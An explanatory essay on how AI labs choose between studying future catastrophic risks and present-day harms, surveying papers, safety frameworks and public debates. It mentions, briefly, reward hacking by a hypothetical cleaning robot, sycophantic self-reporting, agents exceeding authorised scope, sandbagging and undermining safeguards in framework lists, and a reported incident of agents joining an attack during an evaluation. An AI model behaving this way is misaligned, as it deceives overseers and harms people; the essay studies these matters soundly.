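# How AI Labs Choose Between Studying Future Risks and Present Harms

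## What separates a future-risk question from a present-harm question

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a few other companies, known in the field as labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each employs researchers who study how its models could cause harm. Some of this research concerns frontier risks, which are severe harms that could come from abilities the most advanced models are gaining or may soon gain, whether or not the harm has happened yet. Other research concerns present-day harms, which released models are already causing to users or other people, such as discrimination, false medical advice or emotional dependence. No lab has enough people or computers to pursue every question, so each has to choose, and outsiders dispute whether the labs choose well.

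Researchers can work on either kind of question now. A future-risk question might be whether the model now in training could guide someone without a biology degree through making a dangerous pathogen and, if not, how soon a successor might. In *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, Heaton (2025) gave much the same question as an example of his team's work, along with questions about massive cyberattacks and self-improving models. If models cannot yet do these things, the team asks when they might.

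An example of a present-harm question is whether the released chatbot, when recruiters ask it to rank applicants, gives the same CV a lower score if the name changes. To find out, a researcher writes pairs of applications that differ only in the name, submits each pair many times and compares the scores. The result is a measurement of how the model treats people, whereas the biology question leads to a forecast about an ability.

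### Four distinctions under one name

Future-risk and present-harm questions differ in more than timing. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) examined how writers on AI used the words "near-term" and "long-term" and found that the meanings shifted. A 2017 careers guide, for example, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions, each a matter of degree: how advanced the system is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are.

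Four slightly different questions are more useful for researchers inside a company: when a harm occurs, how severe it is, how good the evidence for it is, and whether researchers study it before or after release. The first question covers both the age of the system and the date of its effects, which can differ. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could leave inequalities that last a very long time.

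Their list omits the release date, which matters far more to a company than to a university department. Pre-deployment research is the study of a model under laboratory conditions, usually before the public can use it. Post-deployment research is the study of how a released system behaves in real use and how it affects people. Before release, researchers have only test tasks and perhaps some paid volunteers, so they can miss habits and problems that appear once real users have the system.

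People who treat the four as one end up arguing about different questions. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on such systems arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the real disagreement as being about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now.

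In the five examples below, sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The placement of each example is approximate.

| Example | When the harm occurs | How severe | How good the evidence | When researchers can study it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring advice | Now | Serious for each person turned down; large in total | Strong; paired CVs test it directly | Before or after release |
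| Sycophancy | Now, and perhaps more as people hand over more decisions | Slight in most replies; grave if the user is ill or planning something dangerous | Good for the behaviour, weaker for its effect on lives | Before or after release |
| Emotional dependence | Now, building over weeks or months | From mild to grave | Partial; loneliness may have come first | Mostly after release |
| Help with a biological weapon | Mainly in the future | Up to mass death | Indirect; tests measure ability, not attacks | Mostly before release |
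| An agent acting outside its authorised scope | Now and in the future | From trivial to catastrophic | Direct for the incidents of 2026, indirect for anything larger | Before or after release |

Help with a biological weapon comes closest to the popular picture of a future risk: distant, extreme, uncertain, and studied in the laboratory. Biased hiring advice comes closest to the popular picture of a present harm, except that it can be severe. If one model screens applicants for thousands of employers and marks down the same group each time, the total damage is considerable. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how researchers frame harms to Black communities, makes this point about documented, cumulative harms in health, hiring and speech recognition. Researchers mostly code these harms as bias and publish the work as ethics, and the study concludes that the line between bias and catastrophe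 depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is.

Sycophancy, emotional dependence and agent failures don't fit neatly into either category. A chatbot that praises a weak business plan is a nuisance, but the same tendency in a much more capable model that reports on its own work would weaken its supervisors' control over it. Emotional dependence is a present harm, yet the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for some laboratory findings about future risks, because a week of testing cannot reproduce six months of attachment. With agents, the same mechanism can cause a deleted file or a disaster, so a researcher who studies the small failure may also learn about the large one.

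That continuity affects what counts as safety work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that limiting the field to future catastrophes ignores how much catastrophic and non-catastrophic risks have in common. Under that limit, work on present systems would qualify only if someone could show that its lessons carry over to later ones, and projects on lesser harms would automatically get lower priority.

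Questions can also move along the scale from future risk to present harm. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) described models that were approaching, and in some cases exceeding, undergraduate-level skill in cybersecurity, but were still below the level the company thought would substantially raise the risk to national security. When Anthropic announced its new research institute in 2026, it wrote that it had developed models that can discover severe cybersecurity vulnerabilities, so what had been a forecast was by then partly true of its existing models.

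At least on paper, labs rank problems by more than when they are expected to occur. In a job advertisement titled *Frontier AI Risks Lead*, OpenAI seeks someone to do "horizon scanning" for harms over the next 0 to 24 months and beyond, and to rank them by severity, prevalence, exposure and trajectory. Prevalence and exposure favour common harms such as sycophancy, while severity and trajectory favour rare and growing ones, so the ranking depends a good deal on how the criteria are weighted.

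### What a lab commits when it picks a question

A lab that chooses a question commits staff, computing power, access to data and permission to publish. It can announce an interest in a subject but supply only some of these.

The two kinds of question need different staff, so the people a lab employs often determine which kind it studies before anyone has written a research plan. The pathogen question needs biologists and engineers who can build tests, while the hiring question needs statisticians and people who know employment law. In the research agenda for its Anthropic Institute, Anthropic (2026) expects its Frontier Red Team to take up many of the questions about weapons, cyberattacks and resilience. A core concern of its Societal Impacts team is how AI changes the people and institutions that use it. If a company doubles one of those teams, it changes the mix of questions it studies,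 even if its agenda stays the same.

Computing power matters because experiments on large models use the same kind of chips that train and serve products. A paired-CV test uses little of it, since it takes only a few thousand short requests. Running an agent through long tasks hundreds of times uses far more, and so does retraining a large model to see whether an unwanted behavior comes back.

Labs' clearest advantage over everyone else is their access to data. Before release, only the lab has the model, and after release, only the lab has the full record of how people use it. Outsiders can run the paired-CV test through the public product, but they cannot see how many recruiters rely on the answers. Anthropic presents this access as a reason for having the institute, which can draw on information that only the builders of frontier systems have. Anthropic's agenda also includes the question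 of which tools and transparency rules would let people outside the companies study real-world use.

If a company doesn't publish a finding, it may still use it to improve the product, but nobody else can check the finding or build on it. The reasons for withholding findings differ by subject. A detailed account of what a model got right about a pathogen could itself be dangerous, whereas a count of users who have grown dependent on a chatbot would mainly embarrass the company or expose it to legal liability.

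Written policy settles part of the choice in advance. A safety framework is a company's published statement of which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability that triggers added safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists the usual responses as information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices. At least 12 companies had such a framework by November 2025, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

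The results usually appear in a system card, the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model. An evaluation is first-party if the developer runs it and third-party if anyone else does. The developer therefore sets aside staff and machines at each release for the risks named in the framework, while work on any other harm has to compete for them each time.

### Two fields and a public quarrel

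Two research communities grew up around these questions, and their names, AI safety and AI ethics, are now often used to mean "future" and "present". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the labels this way "for the sake of convenience", describing the ethics community as concerned mainly with immediate impacts and the safety community with existential threats, meaning threats to humanity's survival. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) also distinguish the two by their intellectual origins. They trace safety to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated very advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction. They trace ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and say its researchers ask who is harmed when systems reproduce old inequalities.

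The paper that turned safety into an engineering programme was less futuristic than this ancestry suggests. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley about accidents, by which they meant cases where a designer had one objective in mind and the deployed system produced harmful and unexpected results. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

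- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker route (negative side effects).
- It switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- It must tell rubbish from belongings, though it can seldom ask anyone (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- It carries habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

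Amodei and colleagues thought that discussing superintelligent machines was unnecessary and could make their work too speculative. They hoped their approach would help with both short-term and long-term risks. Sycophancy fits their second problem, reward hacking, well because a model rewarded for users' approval can earn it by flattering them. But they listed fairness, privacy and misuse separately, as related problems for other researchers, and called that research urgent and promising. The separation is a little odd, because a hiring tool that discriminates against its designer's wishes meets their definition of an accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) took three of the five problems and matched each to a real-world case.

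The best-known ethics paper about language models is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked how big a language model can become before it is too big. They warned that huge collections of web text encode biases that could harm marginalised groups. They argued that developers should weigh environmental and financial costs first, choose and document their data, and check a planned system against the values of the people it affects before building it. That last recommendation applies well before release, so ethics research cannot be equated with post-deployment research.

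Safety research also deals with present problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of the two literatures and found catastrophic risk, technical bugs and backdoor attacks only in the safety papers. Bugs and backdoor attacks can affect systems already in use.

Both papers had authors who worked at Google, so permission to publish is relevant here. Amodei and colleagues thanked Google Brain for encouraging them to publish. An opinion piece in TIME says that Google fired Timnit Gebru after she criticised some of its most lucrative work, but Google has disputed that it fired her.

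By then the quarrel between the fields was several years old. In 2016 the researcher Kate Crawford had called worries about existential risk a distraction from AI's real problems. This was an early form of what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, which is that attention to catastrophic future risks takes money, talent or regulation away from present-day harms. The argument reached the general public in 2023. In March an open letter called for a pause in AI development, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also spoke up about the technology's dangers. Then, on 15 May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to focus on today's problems instead of "sci-fi … dressed up as science".

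The statement that most people remember came two weeks later. On 30 May, Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, was the first author of the cleaning-robot paper. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that it was crucial to address the harms people already felt, which the statement itself did not mention.

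Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require an unpredictable scientific advance. If so, they argued, harms that people could reduce now deserved more weight. They also asked why anyone should trust society to handle future systems if it would not do the hard work on existing ones. Only the first argument depends on their guess about timing.

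In June, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* also complained that talk of doomsday let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate on regulation. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in July with *Nature and the Machines*, which described the editorial's side as wanting to dismiss existential risk or treat it as a problem for the distant future. In August, Brauner and Chan took a middle position in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats too.

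Outsiders have since begun using this division to judge the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI developers, grades them separately on "Current Harms" and "Existential Safety."

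## Arguments for and against studying risks before they appear

### The lead-time argument

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind defend studying severe harms before they happen. The paper plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It defines severe harms as incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity. With most risks, developers can see what goes wrong in use and then decide what to do about it. Shah and colleagues argue in a footnote that developers cannot wait like this with severe risks. They therefore limit the paper to severe risks, while granting that others matter too.

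Safeguards take time to develop, and a severe harm may leave no second chance, so the work has to begin before anyone has clear evidence that models are able to cause that harm. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. A lab that accepts the argument will probably spend some of its money on dangers that never arrive. The argument supports starting early, but it doesn't establish how much a lab should spend on severe risks, or that they should take priority over present harms such as biased hiring advice.

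Without some limit, the argument for studying risks before they appear would cover any disaster anyone could imagine. Shah and colleagues therefore keep to risks where they can foresee how models might gain the necessary abilities, and they put off more speculative ones, including new dangers from superintelligence. They focus on misuse by people and on misalignment, which they define as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They leave out mistakes, where a system does harm without knowing it, because they expect ordinary engineering practices such as testing to work well there. They also leave out structural risks, which arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault, because a developer can do little about these alone.

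The plan also depends on progress being fairly continuous. If abilities grow roughly in step with computing power and research effort, researchers can learn something about the next few generations of models by experimenting on today's. Shah and colleagues need this assumption to answer people who would rather wait. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) describe the argument for waiting, which is that future systems may differ so much from present ones that research done now will be irrelevant. They doubt that many people hold this view deeply, and they think current work may stay useful for longer than its critics assume.

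Other people would wait because they expect to get a warning. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligent system could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give it resources and perhaps give it access to weapons, and they could stop at any of those points. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't simply notice the danger and turn the computers off. (He has since come to see AI as an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.)

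Swoboda and colleagues reply that relying on the late checkpoints underestimates a superintelligent system, which could make money on financial markets or manipulate the people guarding the switch. They find the early checkpoints more promising but say that people disagree about which ones matter. A lab also cannot stop at an early checkpoint unless someone has already developed a test that shows the lab has reached it.

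### Comparing the harm averted

To rank a future-risk project against a present-harm project, a lab needs some common measure. The usual one is expected value, which for harms comes to:

**harm averted = probability of the harm × people harmed × share prevented**

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) explain in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that ranking risks by expected value tends to favour extreme ones, because if a loss is large enough, even slightly reducing a small chance of it has a very high expected value.

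In a hypothetical example, two research projects cost the same and address harms that are equally bad for each person affected. The first addresses a present harm that affects 10,000 people a year for five years, and it prevents 20% of the cases. The second addresses a future harm that has a 2% chance of affecting 20 million people, and it lowers that chance to 1.9%.

| Hypothetical project | Probability | People harmed | Share prevented | Harm averted |
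|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present harm | 100% | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 people |
| Future harm, if the chance is 2% | 2% | 20 million | 5% | 20,000 people |
| Future harm, if the chance is 0.5% | 0.5% | 20 million | 5% | 5,000 people |

The two projects do equal good if the probability is 1%. At 2%, the future-risk project does twice as much good as the other, and at 0.5% it does half as much. A lab's choice could therefore depend on whether its staff believe the probability is 2% or 0.5%, and no experiment available to them could distinguish between those figures.

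The inputs for the present harm are much easier to measure. The harm is already happening, so researchers don't have to estimate its probability. They can estimate how many people it affects from usage records or surveys, and compare users who have the fix with users who don't. These measurements can be poor, as they often are for emotional dependence, but more data can correct them. For the future harm, researchers can measure what a model can do and how often a safeguard blocks it in tests. They still have to judge how often someone would attempt the attack, how many people it would reach, and how well success in the laboratory would carry over to the real world.

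Surveys can collect such judgements from experts, but can't turn them into measurements. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how severe they expected various AI risks to be under business as usual and with practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. With those efforts, expected severity was lower for every risk, and it fell further in absolute terms for risks rated higher under business as usual. The larger drops could mean that prevention works best on those risks, that the experts thought work on them was already under way, or that higher ratings had more room to fall. The study's design could not separate these explanations.

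The formula also leaves out the effect of starting late. Suppose the dangerous model will arrive in five years and the safeguard takes four years to build. A lab that starts within the next year averts all 20,000 cases, while a lab that starts two years from now averts none, because the safeguard comes after the disaster. Each year of delay on the present harm leaves another 2,000 people harmed. If the lab knew these dates, it could work on the present harm for the first year and lose nothing on the future one. But it doesn't know them. Shah and colleagues are highly uncertain about timing but find powerful AI plausible by 2030, so they favour safeguards that developers can quickly add to existing training methods.

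Some people go further and argue that decision-makers should plan for AGI to arrive soon because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, since supporters of any extra project can point to a possible catastrophe. The worked example has the same problem if someone raises the 20 million to 8 billion. The future-risk project would then avert 8 million cases at a 2% chance, and it would beat the present-harm project even at a chance of one in 30,000.

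### Probabilities that nobody can measure

Many critics would first reject the 2% figure. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The philosophical paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that if the case for an AI catastrophe is weaker than its supporters think, immediate harms from AI would gain priority over distant ones, and so might problems outside AI, such as poverty and climate change.

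The philosopher Huw Price has replied that decision-makers seldom have well-measured probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) uses the example of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather affected the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned about the seals but had no large statistical trials to support the warning, and managers still had to decide whether to launch. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman thought the risk was nearer 1 in 100. Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

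This rule has a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, anyone can argue for blocking anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price accepts the point in general but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

I think the reply

 works against ignoring AI risk, but it is less help in deciding how much to spend. One expert who believes 0.5% and another who believes 2% would both be well above any bar that Price would set, yet they would rank the two hypothetical projects in opposite orders. Real experts differ by more than that. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yann LeCun disagree so widely that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

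El Louadi (2025), of the University of Tunis, argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the historical record justifies a very low probability of catastrophe in the near term. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than human engineers at designing machines could set off an "intelligence explosion" by repeatedly improving itself. Sixty years later, El Louadi found no case of sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, or misalignment that was both lethal and intractable. He concluded that concern about catastrophe was diverting money and policy attention from job losses, bias and concentrated corporate power.

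El Louadi's broader claim, that current models lack the properties that would make catastrophe plausible, is now much harder to defend after two reports from 2026. METR reported in August that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July. In September, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. Neither case shows lethal misalignment or a model improving itself without people, so El Louadi's narrower claims still hold.

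The sixty years since Good made his argument are also weaker evidence against it than they seem, because it was about what would happen once a machine could outdo human engineers at design, and for nearly all of that time no machine came close. El Louadi's own classification gives some support to early research. He lists difficulties with alignment, the effort to make models pursue what people want, among the observable and highly tractable problems. If he is right, labs can usefully study them now.

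### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Someone has to decide which harms to count, even though the number of people harmed may look more objective than the probability. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, from 2023. In that version, Anthropic defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

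Kasirzadeh objects that Anthropic did not rigorously justify these figures. Whoever sets the threshold has real power, because a company could argue for a higher death toll to place its own model at a lower risk level. The words "directly caused" also exclude cases where AI is one of several causes, such as an arms race that makes war more likely. Focusing on a single model misses harm that several models cause together when each is below the threshold.

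Defenders of the frameworks can reply that any policy that triggers action needs a threshold, and that cases close to it will always look arbitrary. Kasirzadeh calls the frameworks a significant step and proposes that international groups of AI researchers, ethicists and economists work out and justify the thresholds, backed by regulation. Research on present harms needs definitions too, since someone must decide how large a gap in hiring scores amounts to discrimination. But employment law gives outsiders a standard that the company did not write, whereas the 2023 framework left the same company to define catastrophic risk, run the tests and decide whether to release the model.

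### Present harms that accumulate

The worked example treats the present harm and the future harm as separate, and several researchers think this is a mistake. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk builds through many smaller disruptions, which gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

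A scenario set in 2040 illustrates how problems that might be manageable separately could combine into a catastrophe. AI-generated propaganda has damaged public debate, insecure household devices give attackers a way in, surveillance has weakened trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

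Two years earlier, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made a related argument that doesn't assume any future leap in ability. They call something an "existential risk factor" if it makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to handle, even though it may not destroy humanity directly. War between great powers is the standard example. They argue that existing AI systems may already be such factors, because they shift power between states, companies and citizens and weaken the security of information. For instance, competition between the United States and China over AI could discourage cooperation and lead developers to take fewer precautions.

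The formula can account for this. Suppose the present-harm project also lowers the chance of the future disaster slightly, from 2% to 1.95%, because a less damaged society copes better. That averts another 10,000 cases, which makes the project's benefit equal to its rival's. But half of that benefit now depends on a number that nobody can measure, so the project loses its main advantage.

Kasirzadeh considers two objections to the accumulative view. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. This makes a global crisis more believable, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent. The second objection is that nobody can track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and is a reason for better monitoring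 and simulation. That is a reasonable research programme, but for now the 2040 scenario is as much a thought experiment as the superintelligence stories it is meant to balance. Its trigger, a massive AI-assisted cyberattack, is also one of the frontier risks that labs already study.

A lab could accept all of this and still say that the work belongs to someone else. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out for roughly that reason, because these risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't supply. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences, recommends long-term monitoring where widespread effects build up slowly and there is time to intervene. Kasirzadeh proposes that a network of oversight bodies do the monitoring, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. These bodies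 would still need to know how people use released models, and labs hold most of that information.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The objections so far are about whether research on future risks is worth its cost. The distraction argument adds that the attention such risks receive does damage of its own. Swoboda and colleagues found that critics had mostly made this argument in the media, so they put it into a form that readers can check:

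1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
   - It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - It leads politicians to focus legislation on possible future developments.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
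3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 is entirely empirical, and each effect involves two claims, that the pattern exists and that talk of existential risk caused it. Premise 2 is partly empirical too, because it depends on whether attention and money are so limited that a gain for one concern means a loss for the other.

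Swoboda and colleagues find little support for premise 1. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives are prominent in policy debates, as they have been in other industries, though tobacco and energy companies usually played down their risks. On framing, they cite Google's response when its Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate images. Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline. On legislation, they note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

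Swoboda and colleagues also reject premise 2 as a general rule, since attention to one danger can increase attention to others. Survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi support this for public opinion. But Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. They give the example of removing bias and toxic material from training data, which someone worried about current harms may prioritize but someone worried about extinction may consider ineffective.

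The paper's criticism of the causal claims is convincing, because a rise in both investment and alarm doesn't show that one caused the other. Its evidence on what companies and politicians do is weaker, since it relies on a few well-known episodes rather than a systematic count. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so readers may want to see the result confirmed elsewhere.

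More importantly, the analysis is about public debate rather than lab budgets. Public concern can grow, but a lab has a fixed number of researchers and chips in any given month, so premise 2 is more plausible for labs. To apply this argument to labs, one would have to show that concern about future risks leads managers to assign people to study those risks, and that those people would otherwise have worked on present harms. If the company would have had them build products instead, research on future risks has taken nothing from research on present harms.

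### Proposals to work on both

Other writers think the two concerns support each other. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called it a mistake to see the issues as disconnected. One of their reasons, which Price takes up, is that decisions made now can limit the choices people have later (path dependence). Stix and Maas add that near-term problems affect how vulnerable society will be to more advanced systems, and that effects such as surveillance and job automation will probably grow as AI improves.

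Prunkl and Whittlestone are more concerned that researchers who think only in terms of "near-term" and "long-term" may neglect slow changes, such as shifting norms around privacy, as well as effects that will appear in five to ten years. They say most of their own research falls in this neglected area.

Stix and Maas also worry that a public quarrel can weaken a field's influence. They cite a 2003 dispute over nanotechnology that left the public with a caricature of the subject. They contrast it with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists worried about recombinant DNA agreed on shared standards. For AI they propose an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people who can't settle a deep disagreement still agree on a practical measure, each for their own reasons. For example, a researcher worried about bias and one worried about loss of control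 might both support independent testing.

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, suggested three ways the two sides could cooperate: changing norms so that more AI researchers care about social effects, doing technical research that makes both present and future systems safer, and making policy that covers both. Methods may also transfer between them. Kasirzadeh sees mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as growing out of work on interpretable models, which researchers built partly to deal with social risks. Yet *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* found most mechanistic interpretability methods only in the safety literature, so ethics researchers have made little use of them.

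These proposals are mainly about policy and relations between researchers, and don't cover how a lab should divide its staff. Price admits that someone has to choose because time and money are finite, but argues that a joined-up approach would at least reduce inefficient specialisation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends actions that are valuable across several possible futures.

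Suppose the lab in the worked example could fund a third project, at the same cost, that delivers part of the benefit of each of the other two. If it delivers half of each, the lab could do just as well by splitting its budget between them. If it delivers more than two-thirds of each, it beats both specialised projects whether the chance of disaster is 2% or 0.5%, so the lab doesn't have to settle which figure is right. Research on sycophancy, or on keeping agents within their authorised scope, might meet that standard, because the behaviour already causes trouble and could become dangerous in more capable models. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would do almost nothing for job applicants, so the lab would still have to choose between projects like that and work on present harms.

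## What labs say they will study: research agendas and safety frameworks

Labs make part of this choice in public, through their safety frameworks and research agendas. These documents are good evidence of what a company has promised to test but poor evidence of what it spends. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks, for example, don't specify how many staff or how much computing power any risk will get. A framework is a stronger commitment than an agenda because a lab can quietly drop a question from an agenda, but once it has published a capability threshold, outsiders can ask whether a model has reached it and what the lab did next.

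### From a named risk to published research

Biological weapons are the easiest example to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The process runs roughly like this:

1. OpenAI names the risk and works out how a model could contribute to severe harm (a threat model).
2. It sets capability thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention.
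3. It develops a test. Experts write questions on five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong.
4. It assigns people to run the tests and build safeguards.
5. Those people publish some of what they learn.

OpenAI describes its threat models, thresholds and tests in detail in its framework but says little about who does the work. In August 2026, the status of its Preparedness team became a public dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team in July, while OpenAI maintained that the team still existed. Readers could not have determined from the framework which account was right.

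OpenAI also limits its promise to publish. For major releases, it commits to disclosing the scope of its testing and the reasons for its decision, but it may redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property. A threshold therefore usually leads to a release report, but only sometimes to a research paper.

When a model nears a threshold, though, the lab may have to move resources quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI kept many research workloads related to Astra and cybersecurity on hold until they could meet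 a tougher security standard. It also reports that OpenAI gave more computing power to research on how its systems reason and act. Because the attack and the test results came close together, nobody outside the company can tell how much of this response was due to Astra nearing the threshold.

The episode also exposed a gap in the framework. In 2025, OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting it in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level and linked to the framework's 2025 announcement.

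A harm without a threshold, such as biased hiring advice, does not automatically trigger these steps, so labs do not have to study it before releasing a model.

### How a risk qualifies for a threshold

OpenAI gives a risk a threshold only if it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a way in which the capability would cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
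- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could already cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right.

Most present-day harms would fail several of these criteria. Employers were using biased screening software before 2021, so biased hiring advice is hardly net new, and a rejected applicant can sometimes get a remedy. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is newer, but it builds over months and rarely causes death. OpenAI says it made the criteria strict so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

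The last criterion turns Google DeepMind's lead-time argument into a rule for sorting risks. If a harm arrives slowly and a company can repair it, the company can wait for evidence. But this works only if someone looks for that evidence after release, and the framework has no equivalent list of slow harms that OpenAI must measure once people are using the model.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic put on their lists

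OpenAI and Google both use the word "tracked", but for different tiers of risk. OpenAI's "Tracked Categories" are its highest tier, the risks for which it sets thresholds. Google's "Tracked Capability Levels", which it added in April 2026, are a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. The highest tier in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) consists of "Critical Capability Levels", each defined as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path.

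| Treatment | OpenAI, April 2025 version | Google, April 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; stealth and situational awareness; harmful manipulation (exploratory) |
| Marked for further research | Long-range autonomy; deliberate underperformance on tests; autonomous replication; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological weapons | No separate list |
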